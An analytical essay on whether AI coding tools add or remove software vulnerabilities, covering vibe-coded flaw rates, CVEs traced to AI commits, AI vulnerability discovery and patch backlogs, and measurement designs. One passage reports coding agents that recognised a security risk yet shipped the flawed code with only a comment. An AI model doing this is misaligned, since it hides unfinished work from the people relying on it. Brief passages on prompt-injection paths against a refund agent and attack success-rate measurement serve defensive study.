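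The scanner's warnings are weaker evidence than the audit's confirmed vulnerabilities. Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of the new warnings. One of them, which produced 33%, flags automated builds that refer to an outside component by a label its owner can later attach to different code. This is poor practice, but an attacker could exploit it only after gaining control of the component. The scanner can also overlook missing permission checks, the biggest problem in the audit, because it looks for suspicious patterns in code that exists. The vibe-coded rate of 0.47 is close to the audit's 0.41 only by coincidence.

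The projects are also self-selected, since all the developers chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that coverage of each project was thin in the first release, with a median of eight logged sessions per repository. The fourfold difference is therefore a reason to take the risk of vibe coding seriously, but it isn't a reliable multiplier for other projects.

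Counting flaws per line also favours wordy code. If an agent needs 200 lines for a job that a person does in 100, and each makes one mistake, the agent's code has half as many flaws per line, even though the total is the same.

### CVEs traced to AI commits

Another way to study AI-written flaws is to start from published vulnerabilities and work backwards. Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) do this for their *Vibe Security Radar*. The steps, as they describe them in *About Vibe Security Radar*, are roughly these:

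1. Collect security advisories from public databases, and look for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. Use "git blame", a standard tool that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty code came from.
3. Check that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or the email address of a bot.
4. Have a language model study the fix and judge whether the AI-authored commit really caused the flaw or only touched the same file.

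The latest count covers 46,831 advisories from May 2025 to 24 March 2026. The radar linked 78 of them to AI-written code, and 43 of those were of high or critical severity. One is the OpenClaw flaw that let people gain access by changing their display name.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, from April 2026, reports that cases rose from about 18 over seven months of 2025 to 56 in the first three months of 2026, with 35 in March alone. Developers were writing much more code with AI, and people were searching it harder for vulnerabilities, so the rise doesn't show that AI-written code was getting worse. Half of the ten most recent cases on the radar's front page concern OpenClaw, which researchers were auditing intensively at the time.

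The true number is almost certainly higher than 78, because the radar can trace a flaw only if the fix is public and the AI tool left a signature. It had a fix for just 24% of the advisories. The lead researcher, Hanqing Zhao, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. The radar's breakdown by tool therefore partly reflects how reliably each tool leaves a signature.

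Zhao estimates that the real total is five to ten times what the radar detects, which would mean roughly 400 to 800 cases. The estimate relies largely on OpenClaw. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao says that OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded, but most traces of AI were gone, so the radar could confirm only about 20. OpenClaw may not be typical in this respect, so the multiplier is a guess.

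Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound". That is slightly too strong, because the model that checks each case can make mistakes, and a few of the 78 cases may have been wrongly included. But the lab probably missed far more cases than it wrongly included.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but the other advisories include an unknown number of flaws in AI-written code that left no signature. Zhao also warns against reading the figure as a ratio. Even a perfect count would not give a vulnerability rate. Comparing AI with people would require knowing how many lines each had written in the same projects and how thoroughly others had searched that code for flaws.

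### Volume times density

For a whole company, or for everyone who depends on its software, the total matters more than the rate:

total new flaws = lines written × flaws per line

An AI tool can write code with fewer vulnerabilities per line than its users would and still leave them with more vulnerabilities in total, if it leads them to ship enough extra code. If a team ships twice as much code, for example, the number of vulnerabilities per line must fall by half to keep the total the same.

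The table applies the rates from Baumann and colleagues to an imaginary developer who used to write 10,000 lines a year. The last row assumes an agent whose code has a quarter fewer warnings per line than human code.

| Way of working | Lines a year | Warnings per thousand lines | New warnings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10,000 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Together with an agent | 20,000 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
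| Vibe coding | 20,000 | 0.47 | 9.4 |
| With a better-than-human agent | 20,000 | 0.09 | 1.8 |

The better agent still raises the total by half. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what the extra code does. Ten thousand lines of new features might justify 0.6 of a warning, but ten thousand lines that only make the old features' code wordier would not.

The number of vulnerabilities also depends on whether extra code goes into an existing program or a new one. With the audit's exponent of 0.57, a program that doubles in size has about 1.5 times as many vulnerabilities, whereas adding a second program of the original size doubles the total. This stretches the exponent a little, because it comes from comparing different applications, not from tracking any of them as they grew. Vibe coding makes it very easy to start new applications. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report that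 its users were creating more than 100,000 a day in early 2026. If just 1% of those went live with as many flaws as the audited ones, they would add nearly 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities a day. Most would do little harm, because most of the applications would have few users and hold little worth stealing.

There is good evidence from one company that AI can increase output without an obvious loss of quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) tracked 802 developers at a firm that had ordered output to be doubled using AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

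The company made twice as many changes with AI, and the share it reverted stayed constant, which suggests that faster work with AI isn't necessarily sloppier. But the number of reverts still doubled, and if the share of changes with a security flaw also stayed constant, the company shipped twice as many flaws.

The revert rate is a weak measure of security. Developers usually revert a change when something visibly stops working, and a missing permission check doesn't stop anything from working. The login page that skipped the password would have passed any test of whether customers could log in. When somebody finds a flaw, they often patch it and keep the rest of the change, which doesn't count as a revert. Finding a flaw can also take far longer than a study lasts, as it did for many of OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities.

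Tracking individual flaws over time would be more informative. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) does this for AI-authored commits from more than 6,000 repositories. It scans the code before and after each commit, then checks whether any new problems remain in the latest version of the project.

### Prompts, tools and review

Deng and colleagues also tested what would have prevented the flaws in their audit. They picked 70 of the flaws, restored each program to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, with a short prompt like one a non-expert would write. The other setups each changed one thing, and none of the prompts mentioned the particular flaw. Each setup had three attempts per flaw, for a total of 210 runs.

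| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Agent has an added skill with security instructions | 25 (11.9%) |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 (39.5%) |
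| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

Asking for production-ready code or adding the security skill cut the rate by more than half, a large effect for so little effort. The differences among the middle four rows are too small to mean much. All 70 tasks had already gone wrong once, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary code. The baseline agent avoided the same mistake about three times in four, which suggests that luck plays a large part.

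The worst result came from the most professional-looking prompt. Deng and colleagues think detailed technical instructions led the agent to follow the specification literally and use less of its own judgement about security. This seems to conflict with Georgia Tech's advice to give AI tools more detailed instructions, but the two are compatible if the instructions specify what the code must prevent instead of only how to build it. For example, a prompt for the refund wrapper could state that no refund may exceed the price paid and leave the choice of functions to the agent.

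Telling an agent to write secure code can make its programs less likely to work. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, a general security instruction raised the share of secure solutions from 87.1% to 91.2%, but fewer programs worked. The share that were both secure and working therefore rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%, a gain of about three in 240 sessions. The paper's own method, SecGent, reached 93.3%.

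In the replay experiment, by contrast, just asking the agent to review the changes barely helped. The agent probably needs to know what to look for. *SecureVibe* (2026) supports this by comparing successful and unsuccessful runs on SusVibes. When GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was also secure, the model had more often planned for the relevant security requirement and tested it.

In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw came back, the agent had identified the risk but shipped the code anyway, often leaving a warning or a comment instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent's software should prevent the job from finishing while such a risk is unresolved. That could have caught up to a fifth of the returning flaws, but not the larger number that the agent never identified.

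Someone or something else has to check for those. Zhao advises people to review AI-written code as they would a junior developer's work, especially where it handles input or logins. The low rate for collaborative commits fits this advice, but none of these studies measured how many flaws a given amount of review removes. Review also takes time, and a developer who produces twice as much code has twice as much to review.

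## How many vulnerabilities does AI help to remove?

AI tools have become very good at finding flaws in existing software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But a flaw stays in a program until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Open-source maintainers have so far patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, while Mozilla, searching its own code, fixed hundreds in one month.

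### Why finding more flaws can raise the risk

The number of flaws in the software that people are running follows a simple rule:

flaws next month = flaws now + flaws introduced − flaws fixed and installed

The rule doesn't include discovery, because finding a flaw only makes a hidden flaw known. If researchers publish flaws faster than users install fixes, the risk can rise even as the total number of flaws falls.

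Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and 10 public ones that users haven't patched. Each month its developers introduce 10 flaws, researchers publish 10, and users install fixes for 10. Attackers start using 0.1% of the hidden flaws each month and 2% of the public ones, because a published notice tells them where to look. The number of newly exploited flaws a month is then

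1,000 × 0.1% + 10 × 2% = 1.2

Suppose researchers now start using AI and publish 50 flaws a month for two years, while users install fixes for only 40 a month. By then few old flaws are left to find, so researchers go back to publishing 10 a month. Users keep installing fixes for 40 a month, which clears the backlog.

| Month | Hidden | Public but unpatched | Total | Newly exploited per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
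| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 520 | 130 | 650 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 40 | 250 | 290 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

The program has fewer flaws every month, but the number newly exploited each month quadruples before it drops. Over the 32 months, attackers exploit about 96 flaws instead of 38. It then takes another five years at the lower rate to make up the difference.

Most of the extra risk comes from publication. If researchers told only the maintainers, and attackers learned nothing until users had installed the fixes, the risk would fall from the first month. But open-source software can't be patched in complete secrecy, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the code as soon as a patch comes out.

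Google expects a similar pattern across the industry. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicts that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after "a critical window of risk". He adds that most organisations already couldn't fix every vulnerability in their systems.

### From a candidate to an installed fix

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source projects itself. One flaw its models found, in the website and newsletter publishing program Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

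A finding like this starts as a candidate, which may be a crash or only a hypothesis about a flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then have to agree that it is a flaw, write a fix and release it, and users have to install the new version. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows how far its findings had got by 2 November.

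| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patched on users' machines | Unknown |

Most of the candidates haven't been reviewed, so they shouldn't count as known vulnerabilities. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious. The 94.2% also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

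Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This leaves validation to people who may have little time for it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet decided on nine.

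The dashboard doesn't measure the remaining loss, which occurs between a patch's release and its installation. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

### Disagreement over Anthropic's record

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) harshly criticizes Glasswing. It relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the findings.

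| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck notes that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between its September and November reviews, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and finds that the 217 are part of the 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. The dashboard counts a patch even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The ledger's rise of 15 could therefore leave out many of the patches released in those two months.

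VulnCheck also treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws before Anthropic reports them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Such duplicates waste effort, but they don't show that anyone else found the bugs first. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which Cornelißen thinks partly explains its tone.

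The central criticism still holds after these corrections. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's total of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities as of 22 May. By November, Anthropic had reported 3,491 more. Even if maintainers had released all 629 patches between those dates, reports would have outnumbered patches by more than five to one. Some of that gap will close, because many reports are recent and patches take time.

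Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them probably helps to get them fixed. Cornelißen's small project, KIberschutz, also uses AI to search open-source software, and supplies reproducible evidence with every report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Those projects may be easier to work with than the ones Anthropic chose, so better checking may not explain the whole difference in fix rates.

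### Fixes outside the ledger

The ledger covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, fix in their own products. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, partners reported finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, in software they maintain or depend on. Nobody has published how many of these have been fixed.

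Repairs can be fast when the same organisation finds the flaws and owns the code, as at Mozilla. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about two-thirds as many as all the patches counted on Anthropic's dashboard. It pays engineers to check reports and write patches, while many open-source projects rely on a few people's spare time.

AI can also write patches, but there is much less evidence about how well this works. Google says it uses CodeMender to fix flaws automatically, but did not give a success rate in its announcement. The best repair tool that Ma and colleagues tested fixed only about half the flaws. A maintainer therefore has to check an AI-written patch almost as carefully as the original report, so automatic patching would save the most time in projects with thorough tests.

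### What 100,000 CVEs and a 1.4% share mean

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities (CVEs) grew very quickly in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for the year was 100,222 on 13 November. CVE.ICU, another counting service, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new CVEs to the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities.

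The growth was fastest in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks published vulnerabilities, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months, or about 240 a day. Comparing that with CVE.ICU's November total gives roughly 530 a day from September to mid-November.

AI products account for only a small part of the total. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group tracked more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities in 2026, including 782 in agent orchestration frameworks. If that count covers the same eight months, it is under 3% of all CVEs. The surge in CVEs therefore comes mostly from searching for vulnerabilities rather than from flaws in AI scaffolding.

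VulnCheck puts the share of CVEs that attackers exploit at about 1.4% and describes it as stable. This may sound reassuring, but a stable share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws:

2025: 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670

2026, to mid-November: 100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

If AI had mainly found harmless bugs, the share would have fallen by about half. It would also have fallen if attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws. Neither seems to have happened. Attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, so the final 2026 figure could be higher.

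The share depends heavily on who counts the exploited flaws. Google's much smaller counts give shares of 0.26% for 2025 and 0.24% for the first eight months of 2026. Catalogues of exploited flaws had 674 new entries in the same eight months, according to Zero Day Clock. The site does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the total without any change in the software. It also dates an exploited flaw by when a catalogue listed it, which may be long after the attacks began. The 1,400 is therefore a rough estimate, but judging by both VulnCheck's and Google's figures, the number of exploited flaws appears to have risen nearly as fast as the number of CVEs.

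So far, attackers may have been somewhat less likely to exploit flaws that AI found. In July, Poireault reported that attackers had exploited about 1% of them. VulnCheck credits 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of two that have been exploited, including the flaw in Ghost. At a rate of 1.4%, one would expect about six. The numbers are small, and many of these CVEs are new.

However, AI-found flaws don't seem to be less serious than others. In Google's data, 50% of the flaws that AI had probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws than harmless ones.

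### How attackers use the same tools

In May 2026, Google announced that it had identified, for the first time, an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the supplier knows about it. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

Google's later data suggest that attackers have gained more from flaws that are already public. The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), and Mascellino reports the averages for zero-days and for all exploited flaws. The middle row is the average for all exploited flaws minus the average for zero-days.

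| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already disclosed | 2.5 | 7 |
| All | 10.5 | 18 |

Exploitation of disclosed flaws nearly tripled while the monthly number of CVEs rose by about 80%, so more disclosures would explain only part of the increase. The figures fit Google's suspicion that attackers are using AI to study patches, but they cover only about 30 disclosed flaws in 2025 and 56 in 2026, and don't show which attackers used AI. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, so attackers may stop favouring disclosed flaws.

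More exploit code is also being published. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and analyses by mid-August, about 40% more per month than in 2025. Much of what people post is useless, though. Fake AI-written exploits have become common for well-known flaws, and the most common reason the researchers reject a submission is that it contains no exploit code.

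Attackers can exploit a flaw much sooner than the three months that patching typically takes. They were using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of disclosure. A more recent case is OpenEMR, a medical records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck published a large batch of OpenEMR vulnerabilities on 8 November 2026 and set up decoy servers running the program in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, all from 12 internet addresses.

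The decoys don't show how many real clinics attackers broke into, and the 12 addresses may represent only a few groups. But the case resembles the invented program above, because more than 100 CVEs appeared in one month and many users were probably still running an old version. Publishing the flaws also gave clinics the information they needed to protect themselves, and keeping the flaws secret would not have stopped an attacker who had already found them.

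### Removing or blocking flaws in other ways

Patching flaws one at a time is slow, but some changes can remove many at once, such as translating old C and C++ code into a memory-safe language. Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. Of the 95 CVEs it lists publicly, 65 (68%) are labelled as reading or writing outside the permitted memory, or as using memory already released. The share was only 37% in the encryption libraries that Blessing and colleagues studied. Anthropic's figure may be high because memory errors often crash a program, which makes them easy for an automatic search to detect.

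Translation suits AI in one respect, because developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. However, a faithful translation also copies logical mistakes, such as a missing permission check. The new language doesn't prevent every memory error either. One of the 95 CVEs is for the use of released memory in Rust code in Suricata, a network monitoring program. A large translation also replaces code that people have tested for years with code that nobody has used yet.

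Code is simpler to delete if nobody needs it. AI tools could help developers find features that no customer uses and check that removing them breaks nothing. Deletion also removes flaws that nobody has found yet, as it did in BoringSSL. At the help desk, the shop could delete the refund screens that employees stopped using when the agent took over.

Temporary protection can reduce the risk while users wait for a patch. *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Shirudo, a Linux tool that the two companies released in November 2026. An AI agent studies a newly disclosed flaw, reproduces the attack and writes a small program, called a shield, that runs inside the operating system and blocks the behaviour the attack depends on. The operator can watch how the shield would affect normal requests before approving it, and doesn't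 have to restart the service. The shield is retired once the real patch is in place.

In terms of the earlier rule, a shield leaves the number of flaws unchanged but makes some of them unusable. It could be very useful in a case like OpenEMR if an agent can write a reliable one in less than a day. But a shield can fail to block another way of attacking the same flaw, as the filters in OpenClaw did. Shirudo is also a privileged layer of software, so an attacker who could install a false shield might disable or control the service. Its designers require a digital signature on each shield to prevent this.

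### Can developers drain the pool of old flaws?

Suppose developers introduce N flaws a month, and users install fixes for a fixed share r of all the flaws that exist. The pool stops growing or shrinking when the two flows are equal, so its eventual size is

V = N / r

If developers introduce 10 flaws a month and remove 1% of existing flaws each month, the total settles at 1,000. If AI triples the removal rate, the total settles at 333. If AI also doubles the number of new flaws, because developers ship twice as much code of the same quality, it settles at 667. The gain disappears if new flaws triple too. AI can therefore help remove old flaws for a while without making software much safer in the long run.

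Individual well-maintained programs may have few flaws of the known kinds left. OpenBSD's falling rate of vulnerability reports suggested this before the current tools existed. In May, a model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but after hours of checking, the maintainer found that only one was real, and it was of low severity. The later reports also contained no confirmed serious flaws. Curl may still have serious flaws of kinds that current models miss and a stronger model could find.

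Different groups are also starting to find the same flaws. VulnCheck points to an OpenSSL vulnerability that the security company AISLE found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlap could mean that popular projects have a limited number of findable flaws, or only that everyone's tools find the easiest ones first.

Across all software, far more vulnerabilities remain to be found. Anthropic's list of candidate vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the two months to November, although some of that growth may come from searching more projects. Developers are also using AI to write more code. Vibe-coded applications in particular seem to have many flaws and get little review, and most will never get as much attention as curl.

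Using the same AI tools before release would help more than using them afterwards. If developers remove a flaw before anyone installs the code, it never enters the pool, so attackers have no notice to study and users have no patch to install. deSouza expects searches before release to become part of ordinary development. These would lower N, while the large searches of 2026 mostly raise r.

Neither helps much with software that nobody maintains. If the help desk depends on an abandoned package, a researcher can report a flaw in it, but no one will release a fix. The shop would have to repair the package, replace it, or stop using the feature that needs it.

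## What measurements would show the net effect of an AI deployment?

The net effect of an AI deployment is the difference between a service running with AI and the same service without it. A company could estimate this by building both versions and attacking them, by introducing AI at some sites before others, or by tracking break-ins across many deployments. Subtracting the total flaws that AI helps to remove from the total it adds is a poor estimate for any particular deployment, because the two figures come from different software.

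### The quantity to estimate

There are two differences to measure:

change in exploitable paths = paths with AI − paths without AI

change in harm = yearly losses with AI − yearly losses without AI

A path starts with something an outsider controls and ends in an outcome the shop's rules forbid. It counts only if a tester has made it work in the running service. This is stricter than multiplying the number of sources by the number of tools, which counts routes that might work. Ten wordings of the same injection count as one path. A lie that convinces an employee is also a path, so it belongs in the count for the old help desk.

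For each path, the yearly loss equals the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss per success. In this invented example, attackers attack the agent ten times as often because they can automate their emails.

| Version | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Average loss | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee decides refunds | 200 | 10% | $50 | $1,000 |
| Agent decides refunds | 2,000 | 2% | $50 | $2,000 |
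| Agent with a $20 limit per refund | 2,000 | 2% | $20 | $800 |

The agent is five times as hard to fool as the employee, but without the limit it costs the shop twice as much. The limit cuts the loss below its original level but leaves the path open, so the shop needs both measurements.

### Why the usual numbers fail alone

CVE counts depend on how hard people search for vulnerabilities, and popular programs attract more searching. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,492 reviewed GitHub advisories from January to 23 September 2026, compared with about 3,400 to 3,700 in each of the three previous years. OpenClaw had 629 of the 2026 advisories. These counts can't be turned into rates because the advisories don't record how many companies run the affected software or how many were attacked.

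Even the number of affected packages depends on the counting method. In *Towards Measuring Vulnerabilities and Exposures in Open-Source Packages*, Dam and Neumaier (2022) matched CVEs to packages by repository address. They found 13,201 vulnerable Go packages when they counted every package that listed a matching address, and 199 when they counted only the first match. Suppliers and outside databases can also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, as *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) points out.

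Vulnerability density can fall while the number of flaws rises, if the denominator grows faster. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents build 100 web applications, each with and without a paragraph of security requirements. Adding the requirements cut scanner findings per application by about a third but roughly doubled the number of packages the applications declared. High-severity advisories per declared package fell 18% overall, but their total number rose.

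An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

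The rate also depends on who or what judges success. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time. If t is 90% and f is 30% for the first system, the measured rate is 60%. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the second, it is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the second appears safer.

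None of these numbers identifies flaws that AI wrote. Segal and colleagues found signs of coding agents in commits cited by 469 of 35,774 advisories. Like Georgia Tech's count of AI-written flaws, this is a lower bound, because agents don't always leave traces and combining several commits into one can erase the traces they do leave. The cited commits are also usually fixes, so an agent's name on one doesn't show who wrote the flaw. The search can also produce false matches, and the team discarded 29 advisories because two human contributors were named Devin, like the coding agent.

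### Paired builds of one application

The most direct test is to have equally capable people attack both versions:

1. Write one specification and a list of forbidden outcomes, and fix both before anyone starts building.
2. Recruit several teams of similar skill and randomly assign each to build one version.
3. Give every version the same testing hours, budget and number of attempts, and randomise the order of the tests.
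4. Have someone who doesn't know which version was attacked judge whether each attack broke a rule.
5. Compare the confirmed paths, how often each one works, and how much an attacker could take.

Each version needs several teams because two teams can produce very different programs from the same specification. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner examined nine implementations of a small social website, each built by a professional team in 30 hours. The three teams that used Perl produced programs with 4, 5 and 33 known vulnerabilities. With only one team per version, researchers could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of AI.

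In Andročec's experiment, the same agent built both applications in each pair, which avoids differences between human teams. But the two applications didn't always do the same job. The security paragraph asked for password hashing and secure login sessions, which led agents to add login systems to applications that had no users. In a fair comparison, both versions must do the same job, so both versions of the help desk must allow the same refunds.

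*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 developers who wrote part of a web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The researchers found no significant difference in security between the groups. They had chosen the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also excluded 30 of the original 189 participants for breaking the rules on AI use, including seven in the group without AI, and such exclusions can make groups less comparable.

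All three studies vary the methods or tools people use to build software, but none tests whether a finished program is safer with an agent running inside it. The shop could test this by building four versions of its program, with and without the agent, and with human-written or AI-written code. Comparing them would show whether a change in safety came from the agent, how the code was written, or the combination of the two.

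Blinding the testers is difficult because they will usually recognise an agent from its replies. It is easier to blind the judges, since testers can describe each successful attack as an input and an outcome, such as "a customer received two refunds for one order", without revealing who or what approved it.

Testing two versions of a service for the same amount of time can cost different amounts of money. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a benchmark of the security company Snyk's scanner and its AI competitors, reports that scanning 20 applications took Snyk's tool 8 minutes and one AI tool 17.8 hours. The AI tools with known costs ranged from $0.47 to $21.92 per correctly identified flaw. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), two versions of one testing agent cost $18 and $59 an hour but found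 similar numbers of vulnerabilities. The simplest solution is to use the same tools on both versions of the service and limit both time and spending.

The limits should apply to the whole service, even if one version has much more code, because a real attacker doesn't get extra time to attack a larger program. But testers will then examine a smaller share of the larger version and may miss more of its flaws.

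### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items both missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish appear in a second catch. For software, *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes having one team search for flaws and leave them unfixed while a second team searches the same code.

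Suppose two independent audits of the help desk find 30 and 24 flaws, with 12 in common. The second audit found 12 of the 30 flaws known to the first, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 24 findings imply a total of 60:

N = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the audits found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so an estimated 18 remain unseen. After a standard correction for small samples, the estimated total is about 59, with a rough 95% interval of 42 to 75. The audits may therefore have found every flaw or missed more than 30.

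The method assumes that a flaw found by one audit is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Two audits that use the same model will probably violate this. Suppose the program has 60 flaws, of which the model finds each of 30 easy ones 80% of the time and never finds the other 30. Each audit then finds 24 flaws on average, with about 19 in common, and the estimate is

N = 24 × 24 / 19.2 = 30

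Judging by the audits, only about one flaw would seem to remain, when the true number is 31. Running the same model a hundred times would bring the apparent number of unseen flaws close to zero without finding any of the hard ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI audits overlap in this way. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test on mobile applications, 77 successful agent configurations reached only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports that all 15 independent AI runs in one experiment converged on the same general area, but never on the same specific result.

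Audits that use very different methods can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Finifter and Wagner found 71 vulnerabilities by reading the nine programs' code and 39 with an automated attack tool. Only 19 were in both groups, which gives an estimated total of 146. But 18 of those 19 were in one program, for which the estimate is 35. In the other eight programs, they found 41 by reading the code and 18 with the tool, and only one was in both groups, so the formula gives 738.

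The estimate of 738 is almost certainly far too high. The tool found flaws in framework code that the reviewer had not read, but it missed every case of insecure password storage, all of which the reviewer found. When two audits cover different areas, a small overlap in their findings doesn't mean that many flaws remain. Capture-recapture works best when both audits have the same scope but use different people and unrelated models.

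Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited and questions whether a finite total is useful. If so, an estimate of 60 can describe only the flaws that this kind of audit can find. The estimate could still help compare two versions of the help desk, but it could not show that either is nearly free of flaws.

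### Staggered rollout

A staged rollout can show how attackers behave once a real service changes, which paired builds can't. For example, a retail chain with 200 shops could introduce the agent at 50 of them each quarter, in random order. The effect is the change at shops that have the agent minus the change at shops still waiting for it.

Suppose confirmed incidents rise from 5 to 9 per 1,000 shops a year at shops with the agent, and from 5 to 7 at shops still waiting for it. Two of the four extra incidents per 1,000 shops would probably have happened without the agent. A before-and-after comparison of only the shops with the agent would attribute all four to it.

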